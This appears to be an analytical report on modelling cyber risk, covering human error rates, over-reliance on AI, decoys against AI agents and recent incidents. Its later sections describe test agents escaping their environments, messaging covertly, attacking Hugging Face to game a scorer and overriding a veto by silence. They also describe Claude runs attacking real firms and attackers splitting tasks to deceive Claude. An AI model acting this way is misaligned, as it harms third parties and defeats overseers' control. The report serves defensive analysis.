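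None of these studies follows real criminals before and after a defence appears. The closest evidence is that the number of ransomware groups rose after police disrupted LockBit, but the rise could as easily have come from newcomers as from existing criminals regrouping.

Companies could collect better evidence of how attackers adapt by sharing their logs. Suppose 20 similar companies each receive 200 doctored invoices a year, and ten of them install a new filter. If attempts fall to 100 at each protected company and rise to 300 at each of the others, the attackers have probably changed targets. If attempts fall to 100 at each protected company but stay at 200 at the others, some attackers may have given up. The companies would also need to record how the invoices were written, since attackers might send the same number but disguise them better.

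### Do the findings apply to attacks on AI?

GAMBiT's participants broke into an ordinary company network. Someone stealing a model's weights would do much the same, so the findings may apply reasonably well to that kind of attacker. They are less relevant to the invoice ring, which never enters the network and so wouldn't come across a fake account or a tempting note.

Like the volunteers in the uplift trials, the participants weren't criminals and didn't risk arrest. That risk might make real attackers more cautious around a suspicious file, or might make them hurry and check less. Participants also worked alone, while a member of a ten-person gang may have a colleague who notices the trap.

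An AI agent working for an attacker may not make the same mistakes as a human. Several laboratory studies suggest that agents respond to decoys differently from human attackers. In *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), an agent ignored all the decoys placed near a real security hole and stole the protected records in six requests. It did this in both decoy set-ups, but had only one attempt at each.

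Ghifiardi then ran a larger test with a different small model. The agent stole the records in all 20 sessions when the hole was open and in none when it was closed. When Ghifiardi replaced the leaked password with a fake one, the agent again stole nothing, and in 19 of 20 sessions it used the fake password and lost its access. The decoy usually caught the intruder, but it prevented no more thefts than closing the hole did. In another trial, a legitimate AI agent that already had the right password used the fake one instead and was cut off.

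Decoys can sometimes reduce an agent's success. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which decoys beside a real weakness lowered the success rate from 95.8% to 79.2%. But according to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), one attack agent correctly identified decoy systems in 97% of cases when its instructions listed the signs of a decoy, compared with 19% when they didn't. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) argues that an agent, unlike a fixed script, can use such signs to abandon a decoy and spend its effort elsewhere.

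AI agents have biases as well. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) measured anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or suggestion one sees, in ten models. The effect ranged from about 8 points in GLM-5 to 66 in MiniMax M2.5. Sunk-cost effects were smaller, at 4 to 15 points in the six models with a reported total. The tasks didn't involve hacking, but the variation suggests that a trap designed for one model might have little effect on another.

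Other errors may come from how agents work. *AEGIS* (2026) compared AI agents' decisions with what its researchers would expect from skilled human testers. The agents tended to commit early to a narrow approach and deal with problems only after they occurred. One agent began exploring before it had a stable connection and had to break in again each time the connection failed.

Even when attackers delegate work to AI agents, people still choose the victim, pay for the computation and decide when to stop. An analyst might therefore use a model of human choice to predict which company a criminal ring attacks, and tests on AI agents to predict what happens inside the company's network.

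### Is it safe to count on attackers' mistakes?

In the quantal response example, assuming that the ring makes mistakes lowers the expected loss from $1 million per attack to about $900,000. If the company then spends less on protection and the ring turns out to be careful, the lower estimate will have made the company less safe. The danger grows if λ comes from experiments with volunteers, because the most damaging criminals may be much more consistent than the average participant. Decoys that rely on mistakes may also stop working once criminals read about them. Beltz and colleagues argue that their triggers work below conscious awareness and should be harder to avoid, but they didn't test hackers who knew about the triggers.

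However, assuming a perfectly rational attacker isn't always the cautious choice. Suppose the company improves its payment system so that attacks on it succeed only 30% of the time. Attacking the system is now worth 0.9 to the ring and costs the company 3 on average, while attacking the customer list is still worth 1 and costs the company 2.

| Attacker | Loss before | Loss after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
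| Perfectly rational | 10.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| λ = 1 | 9.0 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| Random | 6.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Always picks the target that costs the company most | 10.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |

After the improvement, a rational ring would attack the customer list. A ring that misjudged the two targets might attack the payment system, gain slightly less and cost the company more. Assuming a rational attacker therefore now gives the lowest estimate of the company's loss in the table. The worst case is an attacker who always picks the target that hurts the company most.

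The 2016 survey describes an algorithm called MATCH, which limits how much the defender can lose if the attacker departs from his best option. It doesn't need an estimate of λ, so it is attractive when data on attackers are scarce. But a company that plans only for bad cases may spend heavily to prevent choices that attackers rarely make.

A sensible compromise is to report both a behavioural estimate and a worst case. After the improvement, the company would report an expected loss of about $250,000 per attack and a worst case of $300,000. It could use the worst case to set a minimum level of protection, and the behavioural estimate to choose between defences that meet it.

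Reporting several estimates also shows when the attacker's judgement affects a decision. If the improvement cost $500,000 for each attack the company expected, it would be worth buying against every attacker in the table except the random one. The company could probably use its own records to rule out a random attacker, since a ring that names real suppliers and writes to the right clerk is not choosing its targets at random.

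## Measuring operator error and over-reliance on AI

The invoice company still needs evidence for the assumption that its clerks miss 25% of the doctored invoices that reach them. Engineers in nuclear power and other dangerous industries have spent decades estimating how often people fail at particular tasks, which they call human reliability analysis.

### From a task to an error probability

An analyst first identifies a task and what counts as failing at it. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common distinction between errors of omission, where someone fails to do what is required, and errors of commission, where someone does the wrong thing. A clerk makes an error of omission if she never compares an account number with the supplier's records, and an error of commission if she overwrites the correct number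 with a false one.

The analyst then gives the task a base error probability and adjusts it for performance shaping factors, which are conditions such as stress or a poor interface that make errors more or less likely. A widely used method called SPAR-H does this with a short worksheet. In guidance for its own analysts, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divides the calculation into five steps:

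1. Decide whether the task is diagnosis (working out what is happening), action or both. The method's 2005 manual gives diagnosis a base error probability of 0.01 and action 0.001.
2. Rate eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the interface, fitness for duty and work processes.
3. Multiply the base probability by the number that the manual assigns to each rating.
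4. Raise the result if an earlier error makes this one more likely.
5. Apply a minimum, so that a string of good ratings can't produce an implausibly tiny probability.

Checking whether an invoice is genuine is a diagnosis, so the clerk's error probability starts at 0.01. Suppose it is the end of the month and she is under high stress (×2). The supplier has several bank accounts, which makes the task moderately complex (×2). Her screen is poor because it doesn't show the old account number beside the new one (×10). Multiplying gives 0.01 × 2 × 2 × 10 = 0.40.

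With worse ratings, multiplication could produce a probability above 1. When three or more conditions are adverse, the manual therefore uses a correction, where C is the product of the factors:

**Error probability = base × C ÷ (base × (C − 1) + 1)**

C is 40, so the result is 0.40 ÷ 1.39, or about 0.29. The correction multiplies the odds of an error rather than its probability. Odds of 1 to 99 become 40 to 99, which means 40 errors in every 139 attempts. The resulting probability can't exceed 1, however large the multiplier is.

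| Conditions | C | Simple multiplication | SPAR-H result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| High stress | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| High stress, moderate complexity | 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| High stress, moderate complexity, poor interface | 40 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

In the earlier example, forty doctored invoices a year reach the clerks, so using an error probability of 0.29 instead of 0.40 changes the expected loss by about $4.5 million. The method also helps the company choose what to fix. A better screen would reduce the error probability from 0.29 to 0.04, while removing the stress would reduce it only to 0.20.

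Because the correction applies to three adverse conditions but not to two, adding a condition can lower the calculated error probability. An inexperienced clerk (×10) with a poor screen (×10) has two adverse conditions, so simple multiplication applies and her calculated error probability is 1. If she is also under high stress, the correction applies and the probability falls to 0.67. An analyst could avoid this by using the correction every time.

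The multipliers are hard to check. The SPAR-H manual does not clearly explain where they came from, according to *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, a paper written to fill that gap. SPAR-H also did not settle how to combine conditions. The NRC later paid a national laboratory to examine the technical basis for how a newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, adjusts error probabilities.

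Multiplying the factors also ignores that they often overlap. A poor screen makes the clerk's task more complex and probably more stressful, so an analyst who penalises all three may count part of the same problem three times. In *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors*, Groth (2009) found such overlaps in almost every set of factors that analysts use, but found few methods that account for them.

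### Combining human error with machine failure

SPAR-H estimates a person's chance of error, but an accident at an automated plant usually requires the machinery to fail too. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) models both kinds of failure for a vessel that separates gas from liquid and may explode if its pressure control fails. The control system acts first. If it fails, an operator responds to the alarm, followed by an automatic safety system and, as a last resort, a manual shutdown.

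Wen compared three ways of calculating the chance of an accident. The first was a published analysis that left people out. The second, layer of protection analysis, multiplies the failure probabilities of the four defences: 0.01 for the control system, 0.1 for the operator's response to the alarm, 0.01 for the safety system and 0.01 for the manual shutdown. The third was a Bayesian network, the kind of diagram that Murray and colleagues used for cyberattacks. Its inputs were ten causes of machine failure, such as faulty sensors and lost power, and fifteen conditions that affect operators, including noise, training and fatigue. Wen ran the network with the lowest and highest plausible values for each input.

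| Calculation | Includes people | Accident probability, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Published analysis | No | 815 |
| Layer of protection analysis | Yes | 0.1 |
| Bayesian network, lowest inputs | Yes | 7.6 |
| Bayesian network, highest inputs | Yes | 110 |

The network's estimates are between 7 and 107 times lower than the published one, and Wen concludes that people do a great deal to compensate for machine failures. But the two calculations use different data for the machinery. The pressure sensor has a 1.25% chance of failing in a year in the published analysis, while sensors in the network have a 10.5% to 21.5% chance. The comparison mixes the effect of adding people with the effect of changing the equipment. In the layer analysis, the effect of people can easily be isolated by removing the two human layers, which raises the estimate from 0.1 to 100 per million. That thousandfold difference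 comes entirely from the assumption that operators fail 10% of the time at one task and 1% at the other.

The network's rules for combining conditions also need better evidence. In the one table that Wen prints in full, noise alone gives a 2.1% chance of a problem and heat alone gives 10%. If the two acted independently, the chance with both present would be about 12%, but the table gives 100%. Experts supplied these rules, and Wen advises using the resulting ranges only for comparisons.

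The "AI" in this model is mostly conventional automation, such as a controller that opens a valve at a set pressure. Wen leaves out controllers based on machine learning because industry was still testing them. The model is still a useful template for AI oversight because the operator steps in when the automation fails.

### When the checker relies on what is being checked

Layer of protection analysis assumes that the layers fail independently. That assumption is doubtful even in Wen's example, because an operator who missed the alarm may also fail to shut the plant down. If missing the alarm raised the chance of a failed shutdown from 1% to 50%, the accident probability would be fifty times higher.

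The assumption is even weaker when a person checks an AI system using that system's own output. Suppose the invoice company's assistant blocks 80 of every 100 doctored invoices and marks the other 20 "verified". In a test on all 100, the clerks miss 25. A payment goes through only if both the assistant and the clerk miss the fraud.

| Clerks' behaviour | Misses among the 80 the assistant blocks | Misses among the 20 it verifies | Clerks' overall miss rate | Frauds paid |
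|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the assistant's verdict | 20 | 5 | 25% | 5 |
| Trust the assistant's verdict | 8 | 17 | 25% | 17 |

The assistant and the clerks are equally accurate in both rows, but the company pays more than three times as many fraudulent invoices in the second. The trusting clerks do their careful checking on invoices that the assistant has already stopped. To estimate its losses, the company needs to know how often clerks miss the frauds that the assistant wrongly verified, which it can't work out from the overall miss rate.

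The fourth step of SPAR-H roughly allows for this with five levels of dependence between one error and the next. With no dependence, the clerk's miss rate stays at 25%. With high dependence, it rises to (1 + 0.25) ÷ 2, or 62.5%, and with complete dependence she misses every fraud the assistant missed. The company would pay 5, 12.5 or 20 of every 100 attempted frauds, respectively. But analysts using the manual choose the level by checking whether the two tasks share a crew, a location and a time, and whether new cues appear in between. These questions suit two successive actions in a control room. For a clerk and an AI assistant, an analyst would also need to ask whether the clerk has any evidence besides the assistant's answer.

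### Permission requests in coding agents

Coding agents provide some of the best current data on how people check AI. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, can ask its user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%.

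A high approval rate does not measure how often users make errors. If 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. A user who approves 97% rejects 30, and those might include all ten dangerous ones or none. Other behaviour suggests that many users find the requests a nuisance. About 62% have bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits, so they don't approve everything by reflex, although they may reject a plan because they dislike its design rather than because it is dangerous.

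To measure errors directly, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the evaluation measured. They rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, a classifier that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

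Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. This fits the idea that repeated approval becomes a habit. But the vendor doesn't appear to have assigned session lengths at random, and testers who reached fifty requests may have been quicker to approve from the start.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and was making the case for auto mode, so the study's setting deserves some scrutiny. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose if something broke. A developer whose company's database is at stake might read more carefully. The study also had no comparison group reviewing the same commands under different conditions. It therefore measures how often testers missed a danger, but not how much of that was due to automation bias rather than boredom, haste or not understanding the command. Researchers could separate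 automation bias from these other causes by telling a random half of the testers that a human colleague had written the command.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

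The published counts also make it possible to check whether the testers and the classifier miss commands independently. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed, so 110 of the 1,053 commands got past both.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
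| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they caught only 6. The testers reviewed requests manually, so they couldn't have been deferring to the classifier. Most likely, both missed some commands because those commands looked harmless. Adding these testers as a second check would have reduced the share of missed commands only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

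People might do much better if they saw only the few requests that a classifier found doubtful, because they would have time to read them. But they might do worse if they knew that the classifier had already approved the rest. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to infrastructure, and its earlier article says auto mode does not replace careful human review of those changes. The testers' results show that the value of such review depends heavily on how careful it is.

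These figures come from coding, and security analysts who sort through alerts see a different mix of routine and dangerous cases. A company would have to plant test alerts in its analysts' queue to measure how often they miss dangerous ones.

### Which operators make more mistakes?

About one tester in seven caught the dangerous command. Desolda and colleagues' MORPHEUS framework lists 50 human factors that might help explain why some people catch such threats and others don't. It separates direct influences, such as attention and emotion, from background ones, such as personality, age and workplace culture. It maps these factors to six threats: phishing by email, phishing by text message, phishing aimed at one person, malware downloads, poor password habits and misconfigured systems. Over-reliance on AI isn't one of the six, although several of the same factors probably affect it.

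Desolda and colleagues also collected 99 ways of measuring the factors and 302 reported interactions between them. An analyst can't simply add all of this to SPAR-H, because multiplying that many factors can push a probability above 1. If each of 50 factors multiplied the chance of error by 1.1, a base probability of 0.01 would become 1.17. Some factors also have unexpected effects. One review that the team cites found that people with advanced computer knowledge were more vulnerable to malware, perhaps because they took more risks.

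In *Beyond Technicalities*, a draft paper for a workshop on the economics of information security, Huang, Romanosky and Uchill (2024) tried to narrow the list. They searched about 350 papers, kept 63 that reported statistically significant results and drew out 22 factors. They then asked 49 security practitioners and researchers to rate each factor from 1 to 5, once for how well it indicates risk and four times for how easily and consistently a company could measure it. Eleven factors averaged at least 3 on both counts. The table gives some of the ratings, and its last column shows where each factor fits in the basic risk formula.

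| Factor | Indicates risk | Measurable (average of four ratings) | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace hostility | 4.1 | 2.8 | Number of malicious insiders |
| Phishing aimed at the employee | 4.1 | 3.8 | Number of attempts |
| Access to privileged information | 4.0 | 4.5 | Harm |
| Workload | 3.7 | 3.2 | Operator error |
| Impulsiveness | 3.5 | 2.1 | Operator error |
| Results of simulated phishing | 3.0 | 4.3 | Measures operator error directly |
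| Age | 2.4 | 4.6 | Unclear |

Two of the three factors with the highest ratings are weak indicators of whether an employee will make a mistake. An executive with access to every account might be extremely careful and still worry a security team, because criminals target her often and a single successful attack would be expensive. A company that combined all 22 factors into one "human risk" score could not tell from the score whether an employee was prone to mistakes or was a frequent and valuable target.

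The paper doesn't test whether workforce characteristics improve estimates of a firm's cyber risk. Its ratings are opinions from a convenience sample of people the researchers knew and volunteers from social media. Huang and colleagues say they had no access to data on individual employees across several organisations. With such data, they would combine personnel records, security software logs and questionnaires, and build measurements for one kind of organisation at a time.

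A proper test would start with a model that predicts incidents from technical information alone, such as unpatched software. Researchers would then add the workforce data and check whether the new model makes better predictions for companies that weren't used to build it. Workload might improve the predictions, or it might add nothing if the companies with overworked staff are the same ones that fail to patch their software.

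The improvement could be small because a personality trait doesn't always affect vulnerability in the same way. In the studies that Huang and colleagues reviewed, conscientious people were sometimes more vulnerable to phishing and sometimes less. This may be partly because attackers can tailor a message to the victim, as one of the studies did for conscientious people. The same trait could protect a clerk from one attacker and make her an easier target for another, so no single multiplier for that trait would be right.

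### A three-minute lesson

Companies can train employees more easily than they can change their personalities. In *Think First, Verify Always*, Aydin (2025) tested a three-minute lesson with 151 adults in the United States, recruited online. The lesson taught 76 of them, chosen at random, to think for themselves before relying on AI and to check important information with an independent source. The other 75 had a lesson of the same length on passwords, backups and software updates. Everyone then answered the same 18 questions.

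The first group scored 65.3% and the second 57.4%. The difference of 7.9 percentage points is about one and a half questions, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 13 points (p = 0.0017). It is about half the typical spread of scores (Cohen's d = 0.52). Of the five areas tested, only checking claims against sources and ethical responsibility showed statistically significant differences on their own.

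These results all come from test questions, such as whether a news item was true or whether a statement matched the source shown beside it. Aydin acknowledges that the questions measured intended rather than actual behaviour, and that the trial looked only at immediate effects. The comparison also favoured the new lesson, because it covered the subjects on the test while the other group learned about backups. The trial suggests that people can learn a simple rule in three minutes and apply it to a quiz straight afterwards.

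*CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (Aydin, 2025), a later paper by the same author, makes a stronger claim about the result. It cites the trial as confirmation that some interventions reduce people's "susceptibility to AI-mediated manipulation", although nobody tried to manipulate the participants into a real action. The paper also proposes a formula for scoring risk, but takes its numbers from experiments on AI models, so the data from the trial's 151 participants don't affect the score.

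Evidence from workplaces is less encouraging about training and harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues cite a study of 114,000 employees in which 12% of those with no training clicked on phishing emails, as did 11% of those who had trained once. The rate fell to about 5% with a few more sessions, then rose to 14% among those who had trained most. Extra training probably didn't cause the increase, because companies often send people for another session each time they click, so the employees with the most training tend to be those who keep clicking.

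The trial gives the invoice company no basis for subtracting Aydin's 7.9 points from its clerks' 25% miss rate and expecting to prevent about three frauds a year. The company could measure a lesson's effect by giving it to a random half of its clerks and sending every clerk harmless doctored invoices a month later.

### Do nuclear error rates apply to AI work?

There is good reason to doubt that error rates for control-room operators apply to Claude Code users or to clerks who approve invoices. Control-room operators train on simulators, follow written procedures and work with equipment that isn't designed to deceive them. Claude Code users may face dozens or hundreds of permission requests a day, and criminals doctor invoices so that clerks will approve them.

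The testers' results strengthen that doubt. SPAR-H assumes a 1% base chance of error in a diagnosis, while the testers missed 86% of dangerous commands. For the corrected formula to reach 86%, the working conditions would have to multiply the odds of an error by about 630. An analyst could get close by rating the interface misleading (×50), the task highly complex (×5) and stress high (×2), which gives 83%. But few analysts who didn't already know the miss rate would have chosen those ratings for a short message on a screen.

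Nuclear data also have gaps. Xiao and colleagues list scarce data and continued reliance on expert judgement among the main limits of human reliability analysis as a whole. The invoice company would therefore be using figures that are uncertain even in the industry that produced them.

The objection is weaker against the procedure. Naming the task, listing the conditions and asking whether one error makes the next more likely are sensible steps in any workplace. Whether the right multiplier is 10 or 3, they would lead the invoice company to notice that the account number is missing from the clerk's screen. Until it has better data, the company could try a range of error rates, just as it could try different mixes of attackers.

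Better data would come from planting known errors in ordinary work, as Anthropic's vendor did, and counting both the errors people catch and those they miss. For each planted error, the company should record:

- the task, and how long the person had to do it
- how many similar items the person had already checked that day
- what the AI recommended, and whether it was right
- whether the person had any independent evidence
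- whether they accepted, rejected or escalated the item.

The company could measure automation bias by marking a random half of the planted invoices "verified". If clerks missed 25% of the unmarked invoices and 60% of the marked ones, the mark would account for the 35-percentage-point difference. A precise estimate requires a fair number of invoices. With a true miss rate of 25%, 100 planted invoices would typically give an estimate between about 17% and 33%, and 300 would narrow the range to about 20% to 30%.

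Tests like these have drawbacks. One expert surveyed by Huang and colleagues called simulated phishing "insane and a worst practice" because it destroys trust. Planted errors also have to be rare, or clerks will start looking for them and appear more vigilant than they normally are. A small company might need years to collect results from 300 planted errors, so pooling results across companies would help. There is a precedent in the nuclear industry, where the NRC designed its Human Event Repository and Analysis system to collect observations of human performance from plant events in a common format.

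Configuration mistakes need a separate count, because a clerk's miss rate doesn't measure how often staff make them. For the misconfigured evaluations behind some of the 2026 incidents, the relevant figures are how many evaluations staff set up and how many of those they set up wrongly.

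## Attacks of 2025 and 2026 by a state group and by AI agents

Three recent incidents offer a partial check on whether attackers behave as analysts assume, which analysts can't learn by planting errors to measure how often operators fail. In one, human spies had an AI agent do most of their hacking. In the other two, AI agents being tested on their hacking skills attacked outside companies without being told to.

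| | GTG-1002 | Hugging Face breach | Misconfigured evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2025 | July 2026 | From April 2026 |
| Attacker | State-sponsored group using Claude Code | About 700 OpenAI agents | Claude models in six test runs |
| Who chose the victims | People | Agents | Agents |
| Apparent aim | Intelligence | Passing a test | Completing a hacking exercise |
| Part played by people | Approved the main steps | Underrated earlier warnings | Left internet access open |

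### GTG-1002: spies who delegated the work

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

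The group apparently wanted intelligence. It had Claude sort stolen data by intelligence value, and Anthropic found signs that the group handed its access to other teams for longer-term use. The report doesn't mention ransom demands or sabotage.

Claude Code mapped the victims' networks, found and exploited weaknesses, tested stolen logins and sorted the data. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of this tactical work. Human operators chose the victims and approved the move from scouting to attacking, the use of stolen logins and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The operators also had to deceive Claude, so they said they worked for legitimate security firms and split the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

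If people now do only 10–20% of the work, the same staff could run five to ten times as many intrusions, provided labour was the limiting factor. That would be a large volume uplift. But the report doesn't say whether the estimate includes the time people spent building the system that directed Claude. It also doesn't measure efficacy uplift, because nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the group would have broken into without AI.

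Automation bias can lower an attacker's chance of success as well as a defender's. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained logins that didn't work. The group therefore had to check Claude's results, and an operator who trusted them too readily would have wasted time on useless logins.

Anthropic concludes that less experienced groups may now be able to carry out attacks on this scale. The attackers' reliance on freely available hacking tools supports that view. However, Anthropic calls the operation well-resourced and professionally coordinated, so the case doesn't show that amateurs could do the same.

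All of this is Anthropic's own account of the misuse of its product. The report names no victims and doesn't explain the evidence for linking the group to China. It contains no technical traces, such as server addresses, that other security companies could look for in their own records. Anthropic inferred the AI's share of the work partly from the speed and volume of requests. Several operations per second is good evidence of automation, but the company could see only the group's use of Claude, so the 80–90% figure is a rough estimate that readers can't check from the report.

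### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, while taking a test called ExploitGym. In the test, each agent must use a specified software flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had left out the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

OpenAI published a technical report on the breach in August 2026. On the same day, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research published their own investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It uses the agents' messages and written reasoning to reconstruct what they did.

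OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but some found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. They ran their own code in Hugging Face's live systems, gained administrator-level access and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

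### What the agents wanted

Early accounts described a simple theft of answers. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. OpenAI likewise concludes that they tried to cheat by finding solutions online.

Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flags. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who hadn't used the specified flaw. They hoped Hugging Face would hold clues about how to fool it.

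The investigators had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or logins | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
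| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the agents must have had both of the first two reasons, so the two reports disagree mostly about which mattered more. The classifiers judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues didn't inspect these classifications closely and warn that the two motives were often hard to separate.

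The difference affects what a defender should do. If agents attack to get the answers, keeping the answers off the internet removes much of the reason to attack. If they attack to learn how the scorer works, any system that might hold a clue becomes a target, and hiding the answers may not help.

The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's set-up never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. In Open FAIR's terms, the value they saw in attacking rested on a false belief. An analyst who considered only what the agents could actually gain would have seen no reason for them to attack.

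The task itself also pushed agents towards cheating. OpenAI identified 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no model had ever solved. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents were more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. A human attacker brings their own motive and patience, whereas OpenAI partly determined the agents' motive and patience when it chose the tasks and the computing budget.

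### Skill and headcount

The agents were highly skilled by some measures. They found previously unknown software flaws and, according to OpenAI, went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access in several parts in under 13 hours. But they misunderstood the test they were taking, and one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then took their silence as consent. A single rating for sophistication would not show both their technical skill and their poor judgement.

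Headcount is harder to interpret. On RAND's scale, 700 members would put the group between OC4 (100 people) and OC5 (1,000 people). But those levels also assume a year or more of work, and most of these agents ran for only a few days. Nearly all of them were copies of one model, so they probably shared many weaknesses.

Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of finding a way in. If their chances are independent, 700 agents are 99.9% likely to find at least one. If they all think alike and succeed or fail together, the chance is still 1%. The real chance is between these figures, because copies with different tasks and histories will try different things. The group's success also depended more on its luckiest member than on its average one, because the agents shared what they found. Once one agent on the board found a way into Hugging Face, hundreds of others could use it.

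The agents probably achieved more together than they could have alone. One agent handed out about 10% of all assignments during its active periods, and others specialised in parts of the attack. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but give the others information. A threat model in which each attacker pursues only its own reward would not account for this cooperation.

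An analyst who uses the four-factor formula therefore has to decide whether to count the breach as 700 actors or as one group. Counting 700 actors, each with a human gang's success rate and damage, would make the expected loss 700 times that of one gang making as many attempts as each actor. Counting one group is more sensible, but its success rate should then reflect how many agents it has and how well they share discoveries.

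How many agents joined the attack also depended on contact between them. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and most took no part in the breach. But of the 533 that had already been on the message board for at least four hours, over 90% joined. Some of this gap comes from selection, since agents with impossible tasks were more likely to find the board. Still, tests of one agent at a time could badly underestimate what agents do when they can communicate.

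Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access, including to about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' reasoning. But they had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse the data. They say it made errors and may have described the agents' conduct too charitably. They also couldn't question the main research model, which OpenAI had deactivated. OpenAI's safeguards and handling of the incident were outside their remit, so their report is an independent check only on the agents' behaviour.

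### The warnings at OpenAI

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the operators' part in the incident: OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. OpenAI's own chronology supports this:

- **Around 26 May:** An internal team saw an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access.
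- **27 June:** A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run.
- **5 July:** After an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the software store. They took it offline, blocked the known weaknesses and allowed testing to resume on 7 July.
- **8 July:** Agents found a new way to exchange messages through the rebuilt store.
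- **19 July:** Another alert prompted the investigation that linked OpenAI to the breach. Hugging Face had announced the breach three days earlier.

The staff on 27 June noticed the alert and correctly traced its source, so a simple miss rate would count this as a success. Their error was to underestimate what it meant. It resembles a clerk spotting a doctored invoice and deciding that it isn't serious enough to report. A company that measures only whether its staff notice warnings would overlook such errors. (Stopping that run might not have prevented the breach, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face started in July.)

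The events of early July also show a kind of threat shifting. OpenAI closed one channel, and agents were using another within a day after testing resumed. OpenAI found that the research model had learned during training to improvise ways of communicating. That tendency remained after the message board was wiped, so a new batch of agents could respond to the same obstacle in a similar way without remembering the old channel.

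### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into outside systems. Across those six runs, Claude attacked three organisations using basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords.

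The evaluations used environments from the security firm Irregular. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines did have access. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about the open connection, but it doesn't say which of them left it open. Both could have checked the connections beforehand or watched the logs during the tests. Instead, incidents dating back to April went unnoticed until late July.

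The misunderstanding changed two parts of the risk estimate. In a sealed environment, Claude can't reach outside companies, so the expected loss to them is zero however skilled it is. The open connection made real companies reachable, and the prompt made Claude more likely to attack them because it gave Claude reason to think that everything it found was part of the exercise. For example, Irregular had given a fictional target the same name as a real website. In four of the runs, Claude couldn't reach the fictional company, attacked the real one instead, and gained access to several hundred rows of data.

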